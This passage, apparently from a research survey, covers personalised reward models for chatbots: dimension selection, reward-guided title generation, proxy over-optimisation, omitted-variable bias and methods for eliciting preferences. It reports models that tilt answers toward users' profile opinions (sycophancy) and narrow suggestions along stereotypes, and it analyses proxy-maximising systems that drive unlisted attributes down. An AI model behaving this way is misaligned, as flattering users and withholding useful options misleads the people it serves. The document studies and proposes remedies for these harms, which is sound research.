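The number of dimensions needed to predict users' choices may be wrong for a chatbot that writes answers. Rezk and colleagues tested this by using personal reward models to guide a language model as it wrote. At each step, the system picked whichever of the most likely next words had the best combination of probability and reward. The reward model therefore had to score unfinished text, although it was trained only on complete responses.

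The researchers first checked how often this combined score ranked preferred responses above rejected ones, which they call "policy accuracy". They compared policy accuracy with ordinary reward-model accuracy using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures rank methods in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Tau was between 0.08 and 0.31 on the Reddit summaries, depending on the size of the language model, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM.

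They then built a dataset called Pref-LaMP to test the generated text itself. Each example contains the abstract of a research paper and the title its author gave it. The rejected option is the title of a similar paper by someone else. They fitted reward models to these pairs of titles, then used the reward models to help a language model write titles for other abstracts. They scored these titles with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated title shares with the author's own. The table gives results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

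| Method | Choices predicted | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Shared reward model, averaged over every word | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Examples from similar papers in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

LoRe predicted choices almost 20 points less accurately than the first shared model but produced equally good titles. The two shared models predicted choices equally well, but one produced much worse titles. Kendall's tau between reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative (−0.11 to −0.15) across all methods and four sizes of language model.

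Using the reward models to score their own results was even more misleading. The first shared model scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had improved by only half a point.

Putting examples in the prompt worked best for the larger language models. At 7 billion parameters, examples from similar papers beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points, and at 3 billion by 1.7. (The paper's summary gives 3 to 5 points.) Reward guidance did better on the two smaller models. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains from examples on PRISM, where ROUGE-1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 25.6 with no examples to 29.3 with one and 31.5 with 16. Some of that gain could come from learning the format, since PRISM's chatbots were told to answer in under 50 words. Giving the model another user's examples would help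 separate this effect from personalization.

Pref-LaMP is an unusual test of personal preference because the rejected title belongs to a different paper. A model can often reject it because it doesn't fit the abstract, without knowing anything about the author's taste. This probably helps explain why shared reward models predicted choices so well. The near-identical ROUGE scores also suggest that many of the reward models had little influence on the writing. Using the reward differently, such as by generating several complete answers and picking the best, might have shown larger differences between the models. The researchers didn't test this because they considered it too slow for personalised chatbots.

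Still, held-out accuracy only measures how well a model ranks existing answers. Two reward models for the simulated kitchen robot predicted choices about equally well but led to very different behaviour. Before choosing between three dimensions and ten, a designer could have the chatbot write answers with each model and ask users to compare them blind, as Kirk and colleagues did with their four chatbots.

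## How the retained set can depart from what the user values

A set of dimensions can pass every test on held-out choices and still leave out something users value. Some of the resulting errors appear only when a system starts maximising the reward. Others are already in the fitted weights, either because the weights on the remaining dimensions absorb the effect of the missing one or because people's choices did not reflect their values well. A system that learns from choices between its own answers may also stop receiving evidence about the dimension it dropped.

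### Maximising an incomplete reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine pursues only part of what a person wants. In the model, the world has $L$ attributes that the person cares about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person's utility is $U(s)$, but the machine maximises a proxy that includes only $J < L$ of the attributes. It keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, which the paper calls complete optimisation.

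If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

How much leaving out attributes reduces utility depends on how low those attributes can fall. The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, only slightly below where it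 started, when revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the other two are zero.

A lower floor on the dimension the machine ignores allows much larger losses. Suppose a user's utility from brevity $b$ and accuracy $a$ is $2 - e^{-b} - e^{-a}$, so each further gain in either one adds less utility and each further loss removes more. The sum $b + a$ cannot exceed zero, and the machine maximises only brevity.

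| Brevity | Accuracy | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

The user ends up no worse off than at the start if accuracy cannot fall below −1, but the result is terrible if it can fall to −5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. For any level of utility $u$, however low, complete optimisation ends with utility no higher than $u$ if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true of every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every $u$, the set of possible states with a utility of at least $u$ is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Utility can therefore fall without bound only if the omitted attribute can too.

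The linear rewards common in preference learning do not always meet this condition. Suppose a system can trade brevity for accuracy one for one, and a user gives brevity a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2. The user loses if the proxy contains only brevity but gains if it contains only accuracy. With a linear reward, the theorem applies only if the trade-off gets steeper, for example because each further cut to an answer removes something more important.

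A linear reward can still lead to serious harm if the selector drops the wrong dimension. In the 100-user example, suppose the selector has dropped accuracy, and the chatbot learns to give answers that gain 2 on brevity and lose 3 on accuracy. For a user who likes brevity, the modeled reward rises by 2, but the user's utility changes by 2 − 6 = −4. A user who dislikes brevity can lose just as much if the chatbot pads its answers with inaccurate material. This harm would be hard to predict from the old data, because two answers there typically differ in accuracy by only about 0.2.

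### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy in time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the machine to change the omitted attributes. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, as long as the proxy values the included attributes as the person does. But the machine would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. A dimension that a selector dropped is easier to protect than one nobody thought of, because the dropped dimension still has scores. For example, a designer could leave accuracy out of users' profiles and still require every answer to be at least as accurate as the chatbot's default answer.

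The other remedy is to keep replacing the proxy. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone intervened. The researchers therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers omitted attributes only to raise included ones. They also assume that $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, which rules out increasing returns. The person should then include the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity:

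$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The sensitivity of attribute $i$ is how much utility a small amount of extra resources would add if the machine spent it on that attribute. If the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the machine holds everything else fixed, any gain in the proxy close to the current state is a real gain. The sensitivities change as the state moves, so the person has to update the proxy in time, and the machine must not move faster than the person can react. Holding the other attributes fixed and updating the proxy in this way eventually leads to the best possible state.

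Dimensions can also be selected by sensitivity, which can give a different ranking from a relevance score. Suppose all the dimensions in the 100-user example take the same effort to improve. For a user who likes brevity and warmth, the sensitivities are 2 for accuracy, 1 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, so keeping the two most sensitive dimensions would keep accuracy and brevity. Relevance ranks warmth above accuracy. But computing sensitivity requires the user's true weights, and the weight on accuracy is the hardest to estimate from these data.

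### Chatbots that stay close to a reference model

Complete optimisation is a poor description of how developers usually train chatbots. They often maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the chatbot as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If scores and rewards are jointly normal across the reference model's answers, the average score on each dimension shifts by that score's covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$.

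This makes the loss of 4 in the example look much less likely. Brevity has a variance of 2 across single answers, half the variance of the differences. If the reward contains only brevity, with a weight of 1, and $\beta$ is 1, average brevity rises by 2. Accuracy stays the same because it is independent of brevity. Even if their correlation were −1, average accuracy would fall by only 0.2 and the user would gain 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. For the user to lose 4, accuracy would have to fall by 1.5 units per unit of brevity gained, but in the reference model's answers it would fall by at most 0.1.

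The penalty therefore roughly holds omitted dimensions fixed without anyone having to list them. But this calculation assumes normal distributions. A real chatbot may occasionally write answers that are very short and badly wrong, and training with a weak penalty could make these much more common. The penalty also doesn't improve an inaccurate reference model.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a far more capable system with no such restraint. It knows how the world works and chooses whatever policy leads to the outcomes that score highest on a proxy reward $\hat r$. The designer's true reward is $r^*$, and performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$. To avoid that, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

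$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

$\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the system maximises the best reward anyone could choose without information about the designer's wishes or the world. $\text{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable system could bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these probabilities. If $p$ is small, any single good outcome the designer specifies will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs to specify roughly $1/p$ alternatives.

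Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits. Each paired comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million of them, about four times as many as were used for the Decomposed Reward Models. A large company could collect that many. Marklund and colleagues suggest that realistic figures are far higher, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes, although they do not measure these quantities.

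The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by allowing groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but the groups remain independent of each other. Preference dimensions connect the rewards of different outcomes, because an estimate of a user's weight on accuracy applies to every answer. If a few dimensions capture what someone values, the bound does not apply. The bound is more worrying for any part of a person's values that does not fit into a short list.

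Another theorem in the same paper supports staying close to a baseline. Some proxy, with some limited amount of optimisation, will do better than the baseline however little information the designer provides, as long as the best uninformed policies are not always equally good. The theorem proves that such a combination exists but gives no method for finding it. Its baseline is also very different from a trained chatbot, because it is the best policy someone could choose without information about the world or the designer's wishes.

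### Credit given to the wrong dimension

A missing dimension can distort the weights on the others badly enough to reverse a sign. Suppose a user has a weight of −1 on brevity and 2 on accuracy. In the data, shorter answers also tend to be more accurate, perhaps because the chatbot makes things up when it rambles. On average, accuracy rises by 0.75 for each unit of brevity. If the model leaves out accuracy, the fitted weight on brevity in a linear regression is

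$$-1 + 2 \times 0.75 = +0.5$$

The user dislikes short answers, but the fitted weight on brevity is positive. In general, if the omitted dimension has a weight $w_o$ and rises by $\gamma$ per unit of the kept dimension, the fitted weight is off by $w_o\gamma$. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A Bradley–Terry model also shrinks the fitted weight somewhat, because variation in accuracy that brevity does not predict acts as noise in the user's choices. If that leftover variation has a variance of 0.25, the fitted weight is about 0.42, which still has the wrong sign.

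More comparisons of the same kind only increase the model's confidence in the wrong result. Held-out accuracy does not reveal the error either, because brevity predicts this user's choices in the data. The error matters when the chatbot shortens an answer without making it more accurate. The model then predicts that each added unit of brevity raises the reward by 0.5, when it actually lowers the reward by 1.

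The same bias can make people who disagree look alike. Suppose half the users have a weight of +1 on brevity and half have −1, and all have a weight of 2 on accuracy. If omitting accuracy adds 1.5 to everyone's weight on brevity, the two groups' weights become 2.5 and 0.5. The average weight on brevity rises from 0 to 1.5, and every user seems to want shorter answers, although half of them prefer longer ones.

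The original data in the 100-user example cannot produce a sign reversal this large. Score differences have a standard deviation of 2 for brevity and 0.2 for accuracy, so even with a perfect correlation, accuracy can rise by at most 0.1 per unit of brevity. A weight of −1 would become −0.8 at worst. For accuracy to rise by 0.75 per unit of brevity, its differences would need a standard deviation of at least 1.5. If the scores are in comparable units, filtering by between-option variance therefore limits this bias, because it drops dimensions that vary little between options. Filtering by between-user variance does not limit the bias, because that filter ignores how much the options differ.

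One solution is to keep accuracy in the model with a shared weight, which lets the fitted weight on brevity return to −1. If accuracy and brevity are closely correlated, this makes the estimates less precise. With a correlation of 0.9, the error variance is about five times what it would be if the two were independent. A designer can avoid this by breaking the correlation, for example by asking users to compare long and short answers that contain the same facts.

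Leaving the bias alone can also be reasonable. If a system only recommends answers from the pool that supplied the data, shorter answers will still be more accurate, and a positive weight on brevity will help it find answers the user likes. The argument for correcting the bias is much stronger when the system writes its own answers, because it can then make them shorter without making them more accurate.

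### Choices that do not express values

Even a complete list of dimensions, free of misleading correlations, only explains what people chose, which can differ from what they value. Someone may pick a bulleted answer out of habit, without caring about the format. Someone else may want reassurance late at night but, on reflection, wish the chatbot had told them to see a doctor.

Ignorance is probably the most serious problem for accuracy. Suppose a user weights accuracy at 2 but notices only a quarter of any difference in it, because the topic is unfamiliar. Their choices then look like those of someone with a weight of 0.5. Relevance depends on the squared weight, so it falls from 0.16 to 0.01, and a selector would be even more likely to drop accuracy. Options that differ more in accuracy would not fully solve this, since the user would still underestimate the differences.

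One way to look for such problems is to compare what people choose with what they say they value. In PRISM, participants were surveyed on how much they cared about eight qualities before they rated chatbots' responses. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses these data to test whether people's stated preferences match their ratings.

Their test is indirect. They train a model to predict people's ratings, then invert the ratings of half the users, so that the favourite response of each user in that half becomes their least favourite. This makes the model's predictions for these users badly wrong. The researchers reason that if a user's stated concern for helpfulness really influenced their ratings, the model will have learned that influence with more confidence and will make larger errors after the inversion.

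For five of the eight qualities, users who stated stronger preferences tended to have larger errors. Across 1,355 users, the correlations were 0.18 for helpfulness, 0.15 for fluency, 0.13 for factuality, 0.10 for diversity and 0.09 for safety. The correlations for personalisation and creativity were close to zero. The correlation for "values" was −0.07, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people's answers about it described who they would like to be rather than how they rated responses.

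These correlations are small, and they may reflect how people use rating scales rather than which qualities they value. Some people choose answers near the ends of every scale. They would give extreme answers in the survey and extreme ratings to the chatbots, and inverting an extreme rating produces a larger error than inverting a moderate one. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy found a correlation of 0.14 between prediction error and how extreme a user's survey answers were overall, about the same as for the individual qualities. A better test would check whether people who say they value factuality give higher ratings to factual responses in particular.

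The study does not have good scores for factuality. It scores responses with simple rules, for example treating hedging and citations as signs of factuality and varied vocabulary as a sign of creativity. But a response can hedge, cite sources and still be false. The lack of a correlation for creativity could likewise mean that people don't act on their stated preference, that varied vocabulary is a poor measure of creativity, or that the responses were about equally creative.

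A mismatch between survey answers and ratings also would not show which is wrong. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy treat ratings as the standard and check whether survey answers match them. But someone who says they value factuality and then rates a confident falsehood highly may be reporting their values correctly and misjudging the response. Ratings have the advantage of being about actual responses, whereas people can easily claim a virtue in a survey. An independent fact-check would be more useful for judging accuracy than either ratings or survey answers.

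PEARL is a method for adapting when some of a user's preferences change. After an unusually large error, it becomes less certain about the direction in the model's representation where the error occurred, which encourages it to try different responses, but it stays confident about other directions. In an experiment that inverted half the users' ratings, PEARL averaged a reward of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.601 for a system that always chose the response it predicted to be best. With stable preferences the two were about equal, at 0.681 and 0.684. Inverting a user's ratings reverses all of their preferences at once, so the experiment did not test the partial changes that PEARL is meant for. A system that adapts faster to behaviour will also adapt faster to habits and passing moods, unless it has some other evidence about what the user values.

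### A system that produces its own evidence

A chatbot can also learn from people's choices between answers it wrote itself. If the answers in each pair differ only on the dimensions the chatbot has kept, those choices provide no information about the dimensions it dropped.

Suppose the selector in the 100-user example keeps brevity and warmth. To learn more about a user, the chatbot then offers pairs of answers that differ in length or warmth but use the same facts. If both answers contain the same mistake, the user cannot object by choosing the other one. The variance of the accuracy differences falls from 0.04 to, say, 0.0004. With 100 comparisons, the minimum error variance of the fitted weight on accuracy rises from 1 to 100. With the penalty on squared weights used earlier ($\lambda = 0.005$), the fitted weight falls from about 1 to about 0.02, although the user's true weight is still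 2. A designer who sees this result will think dropping accuracy was right.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's simulations show a similar effect with options instead of dimensions. There were ten simulated users and ten options, and the researchers reversed every user's preferences after training. A system that always selected the option it predicted to be best learned little about the other nine. Its average reward was 0.711, lower than the 0.776 from selecting at random. PEARL reached 0.848 by trying alternatives, but this would not necessarily recover a dropped dimension. If the available answers are all equally accurate, trying more of them will not reveal how much the user values accuracy.

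The effect is also weaker if the chatbot's answers vary by accident, as they usually do. And it depends on the system shrinking uncertain weights towards zero, because shrinking them towards the shared weight would leave accuracy's weight at 2.

### What personal context does to a chatbot's answers

Some evidence suggests that personalisation narrows what users see. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 language models questions on their own, with a profile of the user, with past conversations, or with both. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference.

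The researchers measured three effects. Irrelevant personalisation means bringing personal details into an answer that doesn't need them. For example, one model explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer by comparing it to crime statistics. To measure narrowing, they collected the options that models suggested to many users, had a language model judge which were useful to each user, and counted how many of the useful ones appeared in the answers that user received. In most of the tests, sycophancy means tilting the answer to a neutral question towards the user's opinions. The table gives average scores out of 100, where lower scores mean a stronger effect.

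| | No context | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personalisation | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Includes useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Avoids sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

With both kinds of context, the scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points (the paper calls these percentages). The first drop is less striking than it looks, because a model without a profile can hardly mention irrelevant details from one. The profile caused most of the decline. When the researchers reversed the profile's stated preference, 94.8% of the answers they tested for sycophancy leaned the opposite way.

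The narrowing sometimes followed stereotypes. In answers about ways to earn extra income, users aged 22 or under were more likely to hear about online surveys and small digital tasks, and users in poor physical health were less likely to hear about consulting. The researchers' own procedure had rated these options as useful to the people who did not get them.

Raters did not seem to mind these problems much. With both kinds of context, average usefulness on a five-point scale was 0.5 points higher than with none in tests of irrelevant personalisation, 0.3 lower in tests of narrowing and 0.1 lower in tests of sycophancy. A user may well prefer a short list to a complete one, but someone reading a single answer cannot see which options are missing, so these ratings are weak evidence that the narrowing was harmless.

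A language model, GPT-5.1, did most of the scoring. Six people checked a sample of 102 judgments and agreed with 84% to 90% of them on average. For irrelevant personalisation and sycophancy, they assessed the model's score and explanation, which probably made them more likely to agree.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simple remedy that works like a selector for each request: before answering, the model had to consider whether it needed the profile and past conversations. This greatly reduced irrelevant personalisation in some models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 improving from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped much less with narrowing. The five models tested improved by 5.5 to 14.2 points and still included only 36% to 53% of the useful options. A model that decides a personal detail is irrelevant may leave it out of the answer but still be influenced by it.

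The study supports one premise of the argument, that personalised answers can leave out things the user would find useful. It does not test self-confirmation, in which a system learns from users' choices between such answers and narrows them further. That step is plausible, but the study's models did not learn from users' reactions, and the researchers note that their design leaves out long-term interaction and changes to a system's memory. The study also put profiles into prompts and did not use rewards with selected dimensions.

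A designer can guard against this by reserving a small share of comparisons for dimensions the system has dropped. In the example, if 5% of the pairs had accuracy differences with a variance of 1, the variance averaged over all pairs would be about 0.05, slightly more than in the original data. It would be wrong to create these differences by giving false answers to people who rely on the chatbot, but paid raters could make the comparisons if they know that some answers contain errors and can check them.

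## Asking the user which dimensions matter

A system often cannot tell from choices alone whether users don't care about a dimension or have never seen options that differ on it, but the users may be able to say. In the 100-user example, a user with a large fitted weight on layout after ten comparisons had only about a 14% chance of needing a screen-reader-friendly layout. Suppose the chatbot asks, "Do you use a screen reader?" If 95% of the people who need the layout say yes, and one in 1,000 of the others says yes by mistake, a yes raises the chance from 1% to about 91%.

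Asking users which dimensions matter to them is easier than asking about most other preferences. A system can ask for more comparisons, ask directly what matters for a request, or show users the profile it has inferred and let them correct it.

### Choosing the next comparison

Comparisons require the least self-knowledge, but each one reveals little, so the choice of pairs matters. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, developed an early method for choosing them, called AMPLe. Like LoRe, it assumes that a user's weights are non-negative and add up to one. It starts by treating every such set of weights as equally probable. After each choice, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights $w$ by

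$$L(w) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma & \text{if } w \text{ predicts the user's choice} \\ \gamma & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

and rescales the results to add up to one. The number $\gamma$, which is below one half, allows for mistakes. To pick the next pair, AMPLe looks for one where its current belief makes the two possible choices as close to equally probable as it can.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, accuracy with weight $p$ and warmth with weight $1-p$, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. In the first pair, answer A scores 1 higher on accuracy and answer B scores 1 higher on warmth. Weights with $p$ above 0.5 predict A and the rest predict B, so the pair splits the possible weights in half. If the user picks A, AMPLe multiplies the probability of the upper half by 0.9 and that of the lower half by 0.1, which leaves a 90% probability that $p$ is above 0.5.

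The next pair should split this new belief in half at $p = 0.72$. A pair does this if one answer scores 1 higher on accuracy and the other scores 2.6 higher on warmth. If the user picks the warmer answer, the probability that $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.72 is 72%, with 18% below that range and 10% above it. If the first choice was a mistake, later choices can still correct it, whereas $\gamma = 0$ would have permanently ruled out every $p$ below 0.5.

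Oh and colleagues use this all-or-nothing factor instead of the logistic curve because the curve can bias the estimate towards putting all the weight on one dimension. They prove that the estimate may never converge to the true weights when the curve is used with randomly chosen pairs. But their factor treats every choice as equally reliable, and pairs that halve the possibilities tend to contain options the user values almost equally. For a user with $p = 0.7$, the options in the second pair differ in reward by only 0.08. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this user would choose between them almost at random, but AMPLe treats the choice as 90% reliable.

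In tests with simulated users, responses based on AMPLe's estimates beat responses based on estimates from randomly chosen pairs 76% of the time, with the same update used for both. With four dimensions, the estimates converged within about 20 comparisons for perfectly consistent users and 40 for a less consistent group. That many comparisons is a lot to ask of a real person for four weights. Oh and colleagues also assume that a user's weights stay the same for every request, and they fix the dimensions in advance. If layout isn't on the list, AMPLe never selects a pair to test it, and it treats choices that depend on layout as mistakes.

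### Asking what matters for a request

A direct question can cover a whole dimension, but the system has to know which question to ask. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could work out what to ask. For each user and problem, its benchmark has a profile of which attributes matter, how important each one is, and what the user wants on each. The profile depends on the problem because the same person may want technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain language in an emergency.

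Language models wrote 100 personas and their profiles for the simulated users, giving 10,000 combinations of persona and problem across ten sets of reasoning problems. The simulated users answered only what they were asked. Each of 21 models could ask up to five questions before giving its solution, and GPT-4.1 graded how well the solution fitted the profile. The researchers then rescaled the grades so that 0 meant no better than the same model's generic response, and 100 meant as good as its response when it had the full profile.

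Of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, 61 (29%) scored below zero, meaning that asking questions made the responses fit the user worse. The best score was 40.3 and the worst was −50.4. The models asked an average of only 1.48 questions, and those that asked more tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers set the number of questions, asking more helped on social reasoning and hurt on maths and science. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may ask better questions.

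Personalisation also made the solutions less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of the problems without it, 61.8% when they had the full profile and 60.1% when they had to ask. About two thirds of the 5.1-point loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the preferences, and the rest came from having to ask about them.

The profiles were hard to cover with a few questions. In one, a 70-year-old floral designer asks for help working out how many students at a school party like to dance. Her profile lists 23 preferences, including gardening analogies and collaborative brainstorming. Five questions about one preference each could cover at most 27% of the preferences' total importance, so a model would have to infer the rest.

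Several of the same researchers later built CAPE to do that (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*). CAPE learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It asks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the whole profile, then predicts the preferences it hasn't asked about. With five questions, its responses achieved 80.8% alignment with simulated users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the learned correlations. Choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation.

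Choosing questions by how much they are expected to reveal has the same weakness as filtering by variance. In the 100-user example, asking whether someone likes brevity gives one bit of information because the users are evenly divided. Asking about layout gives only 0.08 bits on average because the answer is almost always no. CAPE's tests could not show this problem because the researchers removed preferences shared by fewer than three users. They also removed the most common preferences to focus on those specific to a task.

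### Relevance as judged by people and by models

A system could avoid asking users if a language model could judge which dimensions matter. PrefDisco relies on such judgments to decide what belongs in each profile. Li and colleagues had three graduate students check a sample and report 61.5% accuracy against the students' majority vote. This is probably the language model's accuracy, on a sample where guessing would score 50%. The paper's appendix describes it as the students' average agreement with their own majority, but with three people giving yes-or-no answers, that average cannot be below two thirds.

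A larger study, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), found that language models consistently judged more user attributes to be relevant than people did. The study used a language model to extract facts and preferences, such as "user is a Java developer", from real people's conversations with chatbots. Three people and five language models then judged 3,969 pairings of these attributes with new requests. They were asked to mark an attribute as relevant if it should affect the response in any way. Each person marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%.

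The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.426 between two people, 0.597 between two models and 0.300 between a person and a model. Because the models agreed with each other more than with people, a designer who checked one model's labels against another's could overestimate how well they match people's labels.

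Much of this disagreement is about how readily to call an attribute relevant. If a person marks 20% of attributes as relevant and a model marks 50%, kappa cannot exceed 0.4, even if the model marks every attribute the person marked. Qwen3-4B, a small model, labeled being creative as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Its explanation was that a creative person might appreciate more examples. After training on the human labels, its explanation was that this attribute should not change a factual answer.

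Training raised that model's precision, the share of its selections that most of the people also considered relevant, from 27% to 61%. But its recall, the share of relevant attributes it found, fell from 94% to 67%. Its overall accuracy was 87%, not far above the roughly 83% it would have scored by always answering no. This is direct evidence that a selector can learn from human relevance labels, but relying on this one to drop dimensions is risky because it misses a third of what people consider relevant.

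Untrained models may be more useful for shortening a list. People considered only 37% of the attributes Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected to be relevant, but Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that they considered only about 5% of those it rejected to be relevant. A designer could use a model to remove the candidates least likely to be relevant and ask people about the rest. Protected dimensions and rare needs should skip this filter, because the few relevant attributes it removes from a long list could include both.

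The human labels are also imperfect. The three people judged strangers' attributes and often disagreed. Even when models used only the attributes that a majority considered relevant, the three people rated 54.6% of the personalised responses as no better than generic ones. A user could reasonably judge both relevance and quality differently.

### Correcting an inferred profile

Showing people what a system has inferred gives them something specific to disagree with. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this using the named dimensions from their weights-to-words pipeline, in two preregistered experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

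- In the first, people only made choices.
- In the second, the screen also showed three inferences from each choice, such as "You love action intensity", which people could affirm or remove.
- In the third, people could move each inference along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The inferences concerned the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, relative to the usual range. For each dimension, the system averaged the values that people had affirmed or selected, counting a removed inference as zero. It then fitted weights to the choices, penalizing weights that were far from these averages. If the screen suggests a value of 2 for action intensity after each of four choices, and the user keeps two suggestions and removes the other two, the average falls from 2 to 1. This pulls the weight towards a weaker preference.

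The table shows the change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points. "Live" results use the penalty strengths in use during the experiment. "Tuned" results use strengths that the researchers chose afterwards by cross-validation, testing them on people whose data had not influenced the choice.

| Comparison | Dilemmas: tuned | Dilemmas: live | Films: tuned | Films: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions compared with random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
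| Adding affirm/remove edits to named dimensions | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding five-level edits to named dimensions | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

Restricting the model to ten named dimensions clearly beat restricting it to ten random directions. The experiments didn't test whether it would also beat a well-penalised model using the whole embedding. The benefit of edits was smaller and less reliable. Affirming and removing inferences did not help with films, even after tuning. With the live settings, it was the only kind of edit with a statistically clear benefit, and only for dilemmas. Edits helped less as the system had more choices to learn from.

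People liked the edited profiles more than these gains would suggest. They compared a summary based on their choices and edits with one based on their choices alone, and on average preferred the edited version in both experiments and both editing conditions. They also rated its predictions as more accurate. Their preference for edited summaries was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, even though affirming and removing inferences had not improved accuracy on films. People may prefer a description they helped to write, so their approval is weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

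The design also limited what people could correct, because they could not add to the ten dimensions, which the researchers had picked from a longer list by their variance across the options. A dimension that never appeared among the three inferences got an average of zero, so the system treated a lack of feedback as evidence of indifference. In the 100-user example, accuracy could get a zero this way if answers seldom differed enough in accuracy for it to appear.

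### What people can report about themselves

Corrections and direct questions both assume that people know what drives their choices. The evidence is mixed. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites recent studies in which people accurately reported how much weight they gave to different attributes, along with a more pessimistic classic paper by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), people chose who should receive a service and then rated how much each attribute had mattered. Their ratings mostly matched their choices, but they overstated their reliance on health issues, especially when the service was a life-saving device. That may be because people feel health ought to matter there.

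For chatbots, the best evidence comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which compares the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 responses. This tests more directly than PEARL did whether people reward what they say they value.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attribute. People who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to responses from chatbots that other participants considered strong on it, but not to responses that scored higher on a measure computed from the text. When people seem not to know their own preferences, the reason may sometimes be that the measure doesn't capture what they mean by words such as "factual".

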